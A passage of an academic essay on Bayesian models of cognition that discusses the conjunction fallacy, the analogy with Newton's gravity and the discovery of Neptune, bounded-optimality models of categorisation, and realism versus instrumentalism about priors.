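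Dividing the work between Marr's levels does no harm when someone eventually does the lower-level part. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) warns that the source of even a clearly patterned misfit is "massively underdetermined", because many different processes could have produced it. He therefore requires a proposed source to improve predictions in areas other than the misfit that suggested it.

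### Building models and defending people's rationality

Crupi and Calzavarini's critique concerns what happens after a rescue has worked. They distinguish two uses of rational analysis. In the constructive use, a researcher assumes that people reason by Bayesian standards and uses the six steps to find a model of, say, memory or information search. They consider this entirely legitimate. The framework is so general that the researcher will almost always find a model that fits the known findings, but nobody has yet claimed that the fit is evidence.

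In the inferential use, rationality is a conclusion rather than the premise it was in the constructive use. A researcher adjusts a Bayesian model until it explains findings that a non-Bayesian account already explains, then declares a tie and prefers the Bayesian account because it has a rational justification.

Crupi and Calzavarini object that how people ought to reason cannot settle how they do reason. They also deny that two models are equally well supported just because they fit the same data. The data may support one model much more strongly if it predicted them and the other was adjusted to match. They call the prevailing style "pure" Bayesian cognitive science, and they admit that its practitioners rarely say openly that a model's rationality is evidence that people reason that way, but they find traces of this view. In a 2003 paper on how people generalise from examples, Sanjana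 and Tenenbaum wrote that their model had a "principled rational foundation" while its rivals needed arbitrary assumptions. In the same passage, they reported that the Bayesian model fitted slightly better and predicted effects of sample size that the rivals got wrong. These are good reasons to prefer the model, so the appeal to rationality is unnecessary.

When two models fit the evidence equally well, someone might argue for the one in which people reason well, on the grounds that evolution and learning tend to produce good solutions. This is an empirical argument, and if people have come close to the ideal in many similar tasks, the next ideal model does deserve a higher prior. But tasks where researchers chose the ideal model only because it was ideal cannot count as part of that record.

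The tie-break also assumes that the Bayesian approach is the rational one. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, compare it with several other formal theories of uncertainty, including one that uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. They conclude that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives. They suspect that many scientists choose it because statistics and machine learning have already supplied the tools.

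### The price of fitting anything

We can calculate how much support a model loses by being flexible. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A rescued model could have fitted any of them equally well, so it gave each a probability of 0.1. A rival gave one outcome a probability of 0.8 and the other nine about 0.022 each. If the two theories were equally probable before the experiment and the rival's favoured outcome occurs, the odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of the rival, and the rescued model's probability has dropped from 50% to 11%.

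After seeing the result, the modeller can choose the prior or the process that gives the observed outcome a probability of 1. This does not help, because that choice was only one of ten equally plausible ones before the experiment, so it contributes only 0.1 to the probability the model gave the outcome in advance.

Flexibility does have a benefit. If one of the other nine outcomes had occurred, the rescued model would have gone ahead by 4.5 to 1, since 0.1 is much more than 0.022. A flexible model loses when a bolder rival is right and wins when the rival is wrong, so it does badly only if there are good rivals to compare it with. (This is one reason why it matters which rivals a modeller leaves out.)

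A model that has been adjusted to fit one result can still regain support from later ones. Suppose the modeller keeps the choices that fitted the first experiment, and the model then gives a probability of 0.8 to a particular outcome of a second experiment, while the rival gives it 0.022. If that outcome occurs, it favours the rescued model by 36 to 1, which more than makes up for the earlier loss and raises the model's probability to 82%. If the modeller had again left the choices open, the same outcome would have raised it only to 36%.

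These figures give a rough version of Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. A patch counts against a theory when it is added, and the theory can make up the loss only if the patch is made specific enough to be wrong next time. A theory that leaves the process unspecified takes the same penalty in every experiment. If the rival is right twice in a row, that theory is behind by 64 to 1.

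### Black shoes and double fallacies

Crupi and Calzavarini contrast the selection task with an account of the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. No prior can make people's answer correct, so most attempts to defend it have reinterpreted the question, as Crupi and Girotto (2014) describe in *From is to ought, and back*. People might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", read "and" as "or", or use "probable" in some everyday sense.

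Crupi and Calzavarini favour an account that treats the answer as a real mistake and uses Bayesian mathematics to predict when people will make it. In Bayesian confirmation theory, evidence supports a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis can be very probable without the evidence supporting it. The numbers below are invented.

| Added detail | Share of female bank tellers | Probability for Linda if she is a bank teller | Probability of "bank teller" plus the detail |
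|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Owns black shoes | 90% | 90% | 4.5% |

Linda's description strongly supports "feminist" but doesn't support "owns black shoes" at all. If people confuse support with probability, they should commit the conjunction fallacy more often with the feminist detail, although the shoes are more probable. Other explanations tend to imply the reverse. If people read "bank teller" as "bank teller without the added detail", they compare 1% for a feminist bank teller with 4% for one who isn't a feminist, and 4.5% for a bank teller who owns black shoes with 0.5% for one who doesn't. They should then commit the fallacy at least as often with the shoes. The Bayesian sampler, in which people estimate probabilities from a few imagined cases, also gives the black-shoes option a slightly higher average estimate than the feminist one, if people use the same number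 of draws for both.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested the prediction in four experiments in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013). The black shoes were only a thought experiment, as Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues note in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* (2015), but the real materials worked in the same way. People thought a mountain climber with a degree in violin was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but they committed the fallacy more often when the added detail was the music lessons. The same happened with a Russian woman living in New York, who might or might not be an interpreter, and with Americans who might be overweight or own an umbrella.

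Tentori and colleagues also argued that their results ruled out the quantum probability model. This model uses mathematics from quantum theory to represent a person's beliefs as an arrow. Each question measures the arrow against its own set of axes, and answering one question turns the arrow before the next. Busemeyer and colleagues replied by choosing a starting arrow and a rotation that reproduce the pattern. Their values give probabilities of 7% for a bank teller, 6% for a bank teller with black shoes and 29% for a feminist bank teller, and they say that many other values would also work.

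Busemeyer and colleagues were right that the results do not contradict their model. But they had fitted it to findings that the confirmation account predicted in advance, so the data support that account more strongly. Evidently, fitting a model to known results is not a problem only for Bayesians. Busemeyer and colleagues are open about having done this, and they propose other experiments to test their model's own predictions. They add, fairly, that their model produces exact probabilities, while the confirmation account predicts only where the fallacy will be more common.

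An early critic of the confirmation account ran experiments in which support seemed to have at best a weak influence on the fallacy, but the account's supporters disputed this interpretation and collected new data. The account also predicts that people will sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts. Suppose two symptoms each have a 50% chance of appearing, and a test result shows that they almost always appear together or not at all. The result might raise the probability of both from 25% to 45% while leaving each one at 50%. It supports the combination but neither symptom alone, so people who confuse support with probability should rate the combination as most probable. *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment* (Crupi, Elia and colleagues, 2018) found a significant number of these double fallacies when doctors judged diagnoses and prognoses.

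Crupi and Calzavarini write that no competing account can anticipate this pattern. That is true of theories in which people average the two probabilities, since an average cannot exceed both, but it seems too strong for the Bayesian sampler. In the earlier Linda example, ten draws for "bank teller" and four for the conjunction gave average estimates of 12.5% and 19%. If the second event were as rare as the first, the conjunction's average estimate would be higher than either event's. The sampler therefore predicts double fallacies for rare events, even when the evidence has no bearing on them. For the two symptoms, the same numbers of draws give about 47% for the combination and 50% for each symptom, so on average there should be no double fallacy. An experiment that varied rarity and evidential support separately could show which account is right.

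## Treating the misfits as evidence about the mind

A teacher has reason to suspect copying if two students give the same unusual wrong answer in an exam, but she learns nothing about copying if they give the same right answer. Fleig-Goldstein uses this comparison to answer the worry that theorists could rescue any ideal from refutation. Many different processes would lead people to good answers, so a match with the Bayesian ideal is weak evidence about how they think. Errors are better evidence, but a theorist needs an exact ideal to identify and measure them, so the ideal is worth keeping even though people depart from it.

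Fleig-Goldstein takes this method from research on gravity. Astronomers assumed Newton's law held exactly and calculated how the planets should move. They looked for a pattern in the differences between the calculated and observed motions, found its source, added it to the calculation and repeated the process. He thinks psychologists can do the same with the assumption that people make the best use of their limited resources.

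### Why Newton treated his law as exact

By 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the orbits of the planets, all about equally accurate. Smith (2014) argues in *Closing the Loop* that Newton soon realized that several theories would always fit the observations about equally well. The planets pull on one another and on the sun, so no planet follows exactly the same path twice, and the true motions are too complicated to calculate.

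Newton treated the law of gravity as exact, although his evidence showed only that it held very nearly. An exact law lets an astronomer calculate what would happen in a simpler world. If the sun were the only thing pulling on a planet, the planet would trace the same ellipse for ever. Smith calls such a result a Newtonian idealisation, because it is only approximately true of real planets but would be exactly true in circumstances the theory specifies. If the law is exact, any systematic difference between the ellipse and the real orbit must come from something the calculation left out.

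Astronomers found such differences one after another. Jupiter and Saturn drift from their expected positions and back over nearly 900 years, and at the peak of the cycle Saturn is out of place by twice the width of the moon. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace traced this to the slight lopsidedness of their orbits, which astronomers already knew about. In the mid-1840s Uranus was out of place by 120 arcseconds, about a fifteenth of the moon's width. Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than this, so astronomers could see the discrepancy only after subtracting the two planets' effects. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune.

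Smith calls a source like Neptune robust because it makes a difference beyond the misfit that suggested it. Neptune is visible through a telescope, and it slightly disturbs Saturn's orbit, an effect nobody had noticed before. On Smith's account, a misfit counted against Newton's law only when astronomers failed to find a robust source for it.

Newton seems to have accepted this condition himself. He could explain only half of the rate at which the moon's orbit turns, and he apparently wondered whether the earth's magnetism caused the rest. But he did not infer the strength of the magnetic force from the size of the gap. A psychologist who infers a memory limit from the size of an anomaly is making that kind of inference. Alexis Clairaut later tried changing the law of gravity, then discovered that the missing half of the moon's rate came from small terms he had left out of the calculation,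 so the law was right and there was no hidden force.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Mercury's closest point to the sun moves slowly around the sun. The pulls of the other planets explain most of this movement, but they leave 43 arcseconds per century unexplained, which would take about 4,000 years to add up to the width of the moon in the sky. Le Verrier tried the method that had found Neptune and proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. According to *The Mercury Puzzle*, astronomers searched for it through the 1870s, directly and by watching for it to cross the face of the sun. They never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the remaining 43 arcseconds without a new planet.

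Le Verrier chose both Neptune and Vulcan to produce misfits he already knew about, so the quality of the fit could not show which planet was real. But a planet of a given mass in a given place also has effects beyond the misfit it was proposed to explain. Astronomers could look for these effects, and they found them for Neptune but not for Vulcan.

Theorists could also have tried to save the old theory by adjusting the law itself. Newton had worked out how a nearly circular orbit turns if the force varies as the distance raised to the power n:

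angle from one farthest point to the next = 360° / √(3 + n)

Under Newton's law, gravity varies with distance to the power −2, and the orbit of a single planet around the sun does not turn. If the power is −2.00000016, the orbit turns by about 0.1 arcseconds each time round, or 43 arcseconds per century over Mercury's 415 orbits. The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this change in 1894. His law could also be tested on the moon. It implied that the moon's orbit would turn about 140 arcseconds per century more than under Newton's law, and by 1903 astronomers understood the moon's motion well enough to rule that out.

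Smith's condition has no deadline. Astronomers kept Newton's law for decades after the search for Vulcan failed, and gave it up only when they had a better theory. They kept almost everything they had learned by using it, including the existence of Neptune and the planets' effects on one another. Fleig-Goldstein hopes the same will happen in psychology. Even if people turn out not to make the best use of their resources, the limits researchers discovered by assuming that they do may still hold.

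### Particles and their price

In the analogy, a psychologist finds that people come very close to the ideal in some task. She then assumes that people always make exactly the best possible use of their limited resources, an assumption Fleig-Goldstein calls universal optimality. Whenever people fall short of the calculated ideal, she looks for a limit she left out, as Le Verrier looked for a planet.

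His main example is the study of how people sort objects into categories. In the first round, Sanborn and colleagues traced order effects and posterior matching to a learner who keeps only one way of grouping the objects in mind, called a particle, and updates it partly at random. In the second round, Icard (2014) asked in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis* whether one particle is the best number to have. He simulated learners who saw a series of objects and then had to guess a hidden feature of a new one. The table shows how often they were right. Anderson's shortcut always puts an object in its most probable group. The counting rule forms no groups. It picks the answer it has seen most often for that object, or guesses at random if the object is unfamiliar.

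| Simulated learner | 3 objects, 3 features | 8 objects, 5 features | 30 objects, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 56.1% | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Anderson's shortcut | 60.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| 1 particle | 57.3% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| 2 particles | 59.6% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| 5 particles | 60.6% | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| 10 particles | 60.8% | 64.0% | 66.2% |

Ten particles did better than one in every environment, by about 3.5 percentage points. If people use one particle, they do worse than a learner with more particles could, and that shortfall is a new misfit to explain.

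Icard explained it by the resources each method uses. If people are making the best use of their resources, keeping a second particle must take more than its benefit justifies. He put that benefit at 1 to 2% of the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong answer. Anderson's shortcut also keeps only one grouping, and it beat the single random particle by 2 to 3 points. Icard inferred that removing the randomness must take resources worth more than 2 to 3% of the difference in payoffs. He cited independent evidence that the brain's computations are noisy, which makes it plausible that removing the noise takes effort.

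Both figures are inferred by assuming that people's behaviour is optimal and finding the smallest cost that would make it so. The second figure also depends on the environment. When Icard changed one setting so that objects joined existing groups more readily, the single random particle beat Anderson's shortcut even with no costs, so there is no reason to infer a cost of removing noise in that environment.

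No one has yet shown that these costs improve predictions about anything else, a task Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges and leaves to future research. Until that is done, the costs could turn out to be like Neptune or like Vulcan. Astronomers inferred both planets from anomalies in the orbits of others, but only Neptune was found.

Icard's table suggests how to take this step. Suppose we subtract a penalty of 1 percentage point per particle for the extra computation. Two particles are then best with 3 or 8 objects, and one is best with 30. If the penalty is 2.5 points, one is best in all three environments. So a researcher who estimated the penalty from one environment could predict the number of particles in another. She could also raise the reward for a right answer. If the penalty is 2.5 points at the original stakes, it is equivalent to 0.5 points when the stakes are five times higher, and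 people facing 3 or 8 objects should switch to two particles. Their order effects should then shrink a little, although detecting this would take many more participants than the 40 in the experiment that Sanborn and colleagues modelled.

Another check is to measure the supposed limit directly. If particles take up working memory, people with more of it should be less affected by the order in which they see the objects. Lloyd, Sanborn and Leslie (2017) examine the general question of how memory capacity relates to learning in *Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?*

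A misfit can also arise because the theorist has miscalculated the ideal, as astronomers did with the moon. In a second simulation, Icard compared people who always base a decision on the same number of draws from the posterior with people who check how demanding a draw is before deciding how many to take. The best fixed policies, two or three draws, averaged 67.4 points. The flexible policy averaged 68.5, even after a deduction for the check. A theorist who had considered only fixed policies would have the wrong ideal and might mistake people's flexibility for a departure from the ideal.

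This points to a weakness in the analogy with gravity. Newton's law determines how much a planet of a given mass and position will disturb its neighbours, but universal optimality implies nothing about the effect of a memory limit until the theorist has listed the methods people could use and the resources each one needs. Many lists may produce the same misfit. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that the best method under a limit may not approximate Bayesian inference, and Icard's counting rule is an example. With 30 simple objects, it beats methods that use one, two or five particles, and it presumably takes less computation.

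### Are more rational models easier to refute?

Fleig-Goldstein's other 2026 paper offers a mathematical reason to start with a demanding ideal and add limits one at a time. Fleig-Goldstein takes the mathematics from Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly, who study which methods of inquiry are guaranteed to reach the truth eventually. The argument uses four definitions:

- A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite amount of data would establish it. An example is that there is life on another planet.
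- A claim is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite amount of data would show that. An example is that the sun will rise every day.
- One hypothesis is simpler than another if, whenever the simpler one is true, the other is false but no data will ever refute it.
- One model is more rational than another if its limits are only some of the other's. A model with a memory limit is more rational than a model with the same memory limit and an energy limit. A model with only a memory limit and one with only an energy limit are not comparable.

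Curves are the standard example. Suppose a biologist can measure points more and more precisely on a curve relating sunlight to the growth of a fungus. The hypothesis that the curve is a quadratic combines two claims. The claim that it is at least as complicated as a quadratic is verifiable, because if it is true, precise enough measurements will eventually rule out every straight line. The claim that it is no more complicated than a quadratic is refutable. If the curve is actually a straight line, the quadratic hypothesis is false, but the biologist can never rule out a bend too slight to have been detected yet. Straight lines are therefore simpler than quadratics.

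Fleig-Goldstein argues that limits on thinking work the same way. The claim that people have at least a memory limit is verifiable, because if they have one, a hard enough task will expose it. The claim that they have no further limits is refutable. If people have only a memory limit, a model that also includes an energy limit is wrong, but researchers can never refute it, because the extra limit might show up in the next task. More rational models are therefore simpler in the sense defined earlier.

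The theorem concerns questions whose possible answers researchers can list in an order that agrees with simplicity. For any such question, some method eventually settles on the true answer, whichever it is, and never abandons that answer after adopting it. Any method with both properties must always choose the simplest answer that fits the data. When the question is about limits, the method must choose the most rational model that the evidence allows.

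A small example shows the value of the guarantee. Two psychologists want to know whether memory limits people's performance on a task, and they make the task slightly harder each time. Until someone fails, the optimist assumes that there is no limit. The sceptic assumes that there is one, but drops that assumption after 50 perfect performances, because if there were no limit he would otherwise be wrong forever. Suppose there is a limit, and it first shows up in the 60th test. The optimist is wrong until then and right afterwards. The sceptic is right for 50 tests, wrong for the next ten and then right again.

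Only the sceptic abandoned a true answer, the mistake the theorem rules out. But the optimist was wrong for six times as long. The theorem does not show that starting with the more rational model gets researchers to the truth sooner or keeps them closer to it along the way. It also leaves out what they already know, and everyone knows that human memory is limited.

The argument assumes that collecting one piece of data never prevents researchers from collecting another. This is false of a single person, who cannot learn the same list for the first time twice, so the argument applies only to features that people share, which researchers can study with new participants. It also assumes that every limit eventually shows up in behaviour and that the true set of limits is among the candidates.

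The last assumption matters most for a programme that can always add another limit. Suppose a biologist measures a quantity that doubles at each step and, after each measurement, fits the simplest polynomial that passes through all the points so far.

| Values so far | Next value predicted | Next value observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 | 32 |

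Each new curve fits all the known data but misses the next value. The error shrinks from 25% to about 3%, so the biologist seems to be getting close to the truth, but no polynomial describes a quantity that keeps doubling. The biologist can go on adding terms forever, and the theorem offers no guarantee because the true curve is not on the list. A theorist who adds a limit after every anomaly could be in the same position. The warning sign is that the number of limits grows as fast as the number of findings.

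Fleig-Goldstein avoids this outcome because he defines limits so broadly that some set of them always makes people's behaviour optimal. In his main example, people have limited perception, then limited memory, then limited resources for sampling, and finally a tendency to take too few samples given those resources. But most people would call that tendency a failure to make the best use of one's resources. In his paper on gravity, the table of possible explanations for a misfit includes the possibility that universal optimality is wrong, but his broad definition of a limit rules that out.

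So the result covers each exact model, which further data can refute, but it does not make the programme as a whole refutable. Fleig-Goldstein describes limits by the conditions in which people fail, such as being able to recall a list of a certain length but not one item more. The theorem concerns limits of this kind, so finding out whether the failure comes from memory, attention or something else requires other evidence. When two models have different limits, the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

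### Using the ideal only for ideas

Zednik and Jäkel (2016) offer a more modest defence in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*. In Bayesian reverse-engineering, a theorist starts with an ideal, adjusts it until it fits people's behaviour, and uses the result to think of hypotheses about the steps people take and how the brain carries them out. Experiments then test these hypotheses. A hypothesis gains no support from having come from the ideal.

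In Zednik and Jäkel's example, people see bars on a screen and sort them into two equally common categories. The bars in category A average 10 cm and those in B average 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in both. An ideal observer answers "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it. Real people usually change over gradually, and some favour one answer. To account for the difference, a theorist can add a limit to the model, change the assumed environment, change the beliefs or loss function attributed to people, or accept that people are not optimal. Zednik and Jäkel admit that there are no agreed rules for choosing among these adjustments.

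A calculation shows why the choice is hard. Suppose one group perceives lengths with a random error of 0.85 cm and otherwise responds ideally, while another perceives lengths perfectly but chooses each answer in proportion to its probability.

| Length of bar | Ideal observer answers "B" | With blurred perception | With posterior matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 cm | 100% | 72% | 73% |
| 12 cm | 100% | 88% | 88% |
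| 13 cm | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The two groups behave almost identically in this task, although the first makes the best use of its eyesight and the second does not. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving people a ruler. If people with a ruler still answered "B" to an 11.5 cm bar only 73% of the time, blurred perception could not be the reason.

Zednik and Jäkel argue that tests like this answer the charge that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable. When two adjusted ideals fit equally well, researchers can prefer the one whose lower-level hypothesis survives testing. They call the ideal's falsifiability "inherited" from the levels below. This is a reasonable way to choose between adjustments, but it is a weaker test of the ideal itself, because a theorist could keep the same ideal and try another process if the ruler test ruled out blurred perception.

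Zednik and Jäkel also call the question of whether people are rational a "red herring" for anyone who wants to find out how the mind works. They consider the ideal useful if it leads to good hypotheses, even if people are far from optimal. Their earlier paper, *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* (2014), explains that the levels are independent in principle but connected in practice, because researchers look first at algorithms already developed in statistics and artificial intelligence. That is how Sanborn and colleagues came to consider particle filters. Zednik and Jäkel expect researchers who work this way to reach different and perhaps conflicting explanations. In 2016 they saw relatively few successes in the study of higher cognition.

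Fleig-Goldstein needs reasons to believe his assumption of optimality, because he relies on it to infer a hidden limit from a misfit. Zednik and Jäkel claim less for the ideal, so they can treat any inferred limit as a guess until someone tests it separately. Fleig-Goldstein's stronger claim would be justified if limits inferred from one misfit regularly turned up in unrelated tasks, since a false assumption would be unlikely to keep leading researchers to real limits. The categorisation research has not yet shown this.

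### When to give up on optimality

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that nobody can yet say whether the mind is well designed for thinking, because researchers would first have to find all the details that affect how people think. This standard is too strict, since there will always be more details to find. Astronomers did not have to catalogue every asteroid to conclude that Vulcan did not exist.

A defender should give up the assumption that people make the best use of their resources on a particular task if people could use a better method with no more time or effort and do not use it. Icard's 30-object environment would provide such a case if experiments showed that people there behave like learners with one particle, who are right 62.5% of the time, and that the counting rule, which is right 65.4% of the time, takes less time and effort. A defender could reply that people do not know in advance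 how many objects they will see. In an even mix of Icard's three environments, one particle is right 60.0% of the time on average and the counting rule 59.0%. This is a fair reply, but it commits the defender to a claim about how often people meet each kind of problem, which researchers can check.

A defender should also give up if the misfit remains after experimenters remove every limit that is supposed to explain it. Proposing another limit is reasonable if the theorist can say where else its effects should appear. If several such limits have failed their tests, as the proposed planet Vulcan did, the assumption of optimality is the most likely source of the misfit.

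Researchers can give up the assumption of optimality in one area and keep it in others. Engineers still use Newton's law to plan most space flights, because general relativity implies that the law's errors are tiny when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Psychologists have no comparable theory that specifies where people should be close to optimal. Lieder and Griffiths made a start by suggesting that their method should work best for familiar tasks in which mistakes matter. If people were just as far from the ideal in those tasks as in strange and trivial ones, that would be good evidence that the optimality assumption is wrong.

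## Testing what a Bayesian model says about mental processes

Two psychologists can use the same Bayesian equations and disagree about what would refute them. An instrumentalist treats the equations as a tool for predicting what people do, so finding that nobody's brain stores a prior would not refute her view. A realist thinks people actually have the prior in the equations and combine it with the evidence, so the same finding would refute his.

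### A tool or a description?

Colombo and Seriès (2012), in *Bayes in the Brain*, defend instrumentalism by examining an experiment on sight and touch. Ernst and Banks had asked people which of two ridges was taller, letting them look, touch, or do both. The ideal way to combine the senses is to average the seen and felt heights, with more weight on the sense whose estimates vary less:

weight on sight = touch variance / (sight variance + touch variance)

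Suppose estimates by sight have a variance of 1 and estimates by touch a variance of 4. Sight gets a weight of 0.8, so a ridge that looks 55 mm high and feels 50 mm high should seem 54 mm high. If the experimenter blurs the picture until sight also has a variance of 4, the two senses get equal weight and the estimate drops to 52.5 mm. Ernst and Banks measured how much people's judgements varied with each sense alone and calculated how much they should vary with both. The variation they measured with both senses together was very close to the calculated figure.

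A realist concludes that the nervous system keeps track of how reliable each sense is. Colombo and Seriès think this is premature. The experiment compares performance with a benchmark and does not look at how people achieve it. People might have learned by trial and error which response suits each combination of sights and touches, and stored the results in something like a table. Modellers also tend to choose priors and loss functions that keep the mathematics simple. Ernst and Banks assumed that every height was equally likely beforehand and that errors matter in proportion to their square, but when Körding and Wolpert estimated people's loss function in a movement task, large errors mattered much less than that. (The choice is harmless for the ridges, because with a bell-shaped posterior any loss that grows equally in both directions gives the same best estimate.)

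Colombo and Seriès compare Bayesian models with Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse. The equations predicted very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Colombo and Seriès would become realists about Bayesian models if the models led to good predictions about neurons. Ma and colleagues made one such prediction in 2006, that under certain conditions neurons receiving both visual and touch signals should respond to the two together with the sum of their responses to each alone.

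Colombo and colleagues recommend agnosticism about the Bayesian approach as a whole. Its supporters often start from the fact that the mind has to cope with uncertainty. This does not show that the mind uses Bayes' rule to do so, and researchers seldom consider the alternatives.

Instrumentalism has two drawbacks that defenders of Bayesian models may not notice. An instrumentalist can ignore findings about mental processes, but she cannot explain why her predictions succeed. She also cannot blame failed predictions on memory or haste distorting a computation people are really attempting, because she treats the model only as a tool for predicting responses. A wrong prediction therefore counts against the model.

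Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, argues for realism about the models that explain the most. Physicists believe in subatomic particles because theories that include them explain so much, and he thinks we should believe in priors and posteriors for the same reason. The philosopher Ned Block objects that natural selection could produce behaviour that fits Bayesian norms without any probabilities in the head. He cites an experiment with pea plants, which have no nervous system. Each plant's roots grew in two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average supply was high and in the variable pot when it was low, as the theory of rational choice would recommend.

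Rescorla replies that nobody has offered a Bayesian model of root growth, with a prior and a likelihood, that makes precise predictions about several phenomena. Bayesian models of motion perception and navigation do this, and he knows of no rival that does it as well. This is a reasonable answer to a rival that is merely possible, but it is weaker if Colombo and colleagues are right that researchers have neglected the alternatives, because the lack of good rivals may then be partly due to that neglect.

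Rescorla also defends realism by pointing to how people's responses change. In one experiment, people reproduced distances they had travelled in virtual reality, and their estimates drifted towards the average of the distances used in the experiment. A realist can say that people updated their prior. Learning from rewards cannot easily explain the drift, since people received almost no feedback. Block answers that whatever imitates the effect of a prior might also imitate the effect of a changed prior. Rescorla asks for a theory that explains how.

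A simple candidate is a habit of blending each new distance with recent ones in fixed proportions, which requires neither feedback nor probabilities. The ridge calculation shows how to test it. An ideal reasoner leans more on past experience when the present evidence is poor, but someone who blends in fixed proportions does not. Rescorla reports that in another navigation study, errors grew when the experimenters degraded the visual cue to participants' speed, as a Bayesian model predicted. This is better evidence for realism than the drift alone.

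Realists are at greater risk of refutation than instrumentalists, but Rescorla limits the risk in two ways. He takes no position on how the brain stores probabilities, which might be through firing patterns that encode the average and spread of a distribution, through random fluctuations that act as samples from it, or in some other way. He also thinks that mistakes about explicit probabilities, such as those in the Linda problem, are poor evidence against the theory, just as failing a logic class does not show that a student never reasons logically. Both points are sensible, but they mean that realists need experiments that reveal probabilities people use without stating them.

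### Leaving out the process, or simplifying it

In 2008, David Danks rejected the common view among philosophers that a theorist who leaves out the mental process is an instrumentalist. Williams and Drayson agree with him in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*. They distinguish black-box models, which describe only how outputs depend on inputs, from mechanistic ones, which describe what happens in between. A theorist can be a realist or an instrumentalist about either kind. For example, someone might describe the brain's calculations in detail but regard talk of neurons drawing inferences as a useful fiction.

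Biologists are comfortable with realism about a black box, a system whose inner workings are unknown. Some cicadas emerge from the ground at intervals of a prime number of years, and one explanation is that this helps them avoid enemies with shorter cycles. If they emerged every 12 years, they would meet an enemy with a four-year cycle every time, whereas with a 13-year interval they meet it only every 52 years. This explanation is true or false whether or not anyone knows how cicadas count. In the same way, a psychologist can hold that people really do compute something close to the Bayesian ideal, and that they do so because it works, without taking a view on the steps they use. Her claim is false if people compute a different function or compute it for a different reason.

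In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) criticises another argument for instrumentalism, which he calls the literalist fallacy. Some philosophers argue that neuroscientists' models can only be tools because they contain idealisations and so do not literally match the brain. But physicists simplify all the time and still take their theories to describe the world.

Kirchhoff is right that idealisation does not imply instrumentalism, but idealisation does not support realism either. A realist has to say which parts of the model are simplifications and which are meant to be true. If exact arithmetic is the simplification, she can still claim that people have priors and rely on them more when the evidence is poor, and experiments can check this. If she decides what was a simplification only after seeing the results, she protects her model from refutation in the same way as the psychologist in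 the imaginary town who left out base rates.

### Recombining what people have learned

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed testing whether people can transfer what they have learned to a new combination of priors and payoffs, to distinguish a person who combines the two from one who has memorised what works.

Suppose people see blurry shapes and have to say whether each is an A or a B. In one task, A is three times as common and all correct answers earn the same. The ideal reasoner answers A unless the shape favours B by more than 3 to 1. In another task, A and B are equally common, but recognising an A earns four times as much as recognising a B, so the ideal reasoner answers A unless the shape favours B by more than 4 to 1. People practise both tasks until they do well. Then they get a task in which A is three times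 as common and worth four times as much, so the threshold should be 12 to 1.

A person who has stored the frequencies and payoffs separately can multiply them and do well immediately, whereas someone who has stored only the responses has thresholds of 3 and 4 to draw on and must learn the new one from experience. The experimenter should therefore give no feedback on the new task, or look only at the first few trials. The test is also better because both changes favour A. If the payoffs had favoured B, the right threshold would lie between the two practised ones, and people could get close to it by compromising.

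Passing this test would still not show that people calculate probabilities. They might have learned to lean a certain distance towards A when it is common and a certain distance when it pays more, and then added the two. An experimenter can rule this out by also changing how clear the shapes are. Psychologists describe the evidence on each trial as a point on a scale, with one bell curve for A and another for B. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it is larger for clearer shapes. The ideal reasoner should lean towards A by

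lean = log(prior odds × payoff ratio) / d′

which for odds of 12 to 1 is about 2.5 units when d′ is 1 and 1.2 units when d′ is 2. Someone who adds fixed distances will lean too far once the shapes get clearer.

If people failed to carry a prior and loss function over from one task to another, the result would be harder to interpret. Colombo and Seriès mention the worry that people may have a different prior and loss function for each kind of task, even if they do use Bayes' rule. When Colombo and Seriès wrote, few researchers had used Bayesian models to test for this kind of transfer. They cite an exception by Adams and colleagues, who showed people objects lit from an unusual direction and found that their judgements of both shape and lightness changed, as if both relied on one assumption about where light comes from.

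### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose asking, for each task, whether people's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule. A model meets their criterion if it includes the rule as a step, even if its priors and payoffs are wrong. A person who starts the cab problem with even odds and then multiplies by the witness's likelihood ratio meets it, despite ignoring how rare Blue cabs are.

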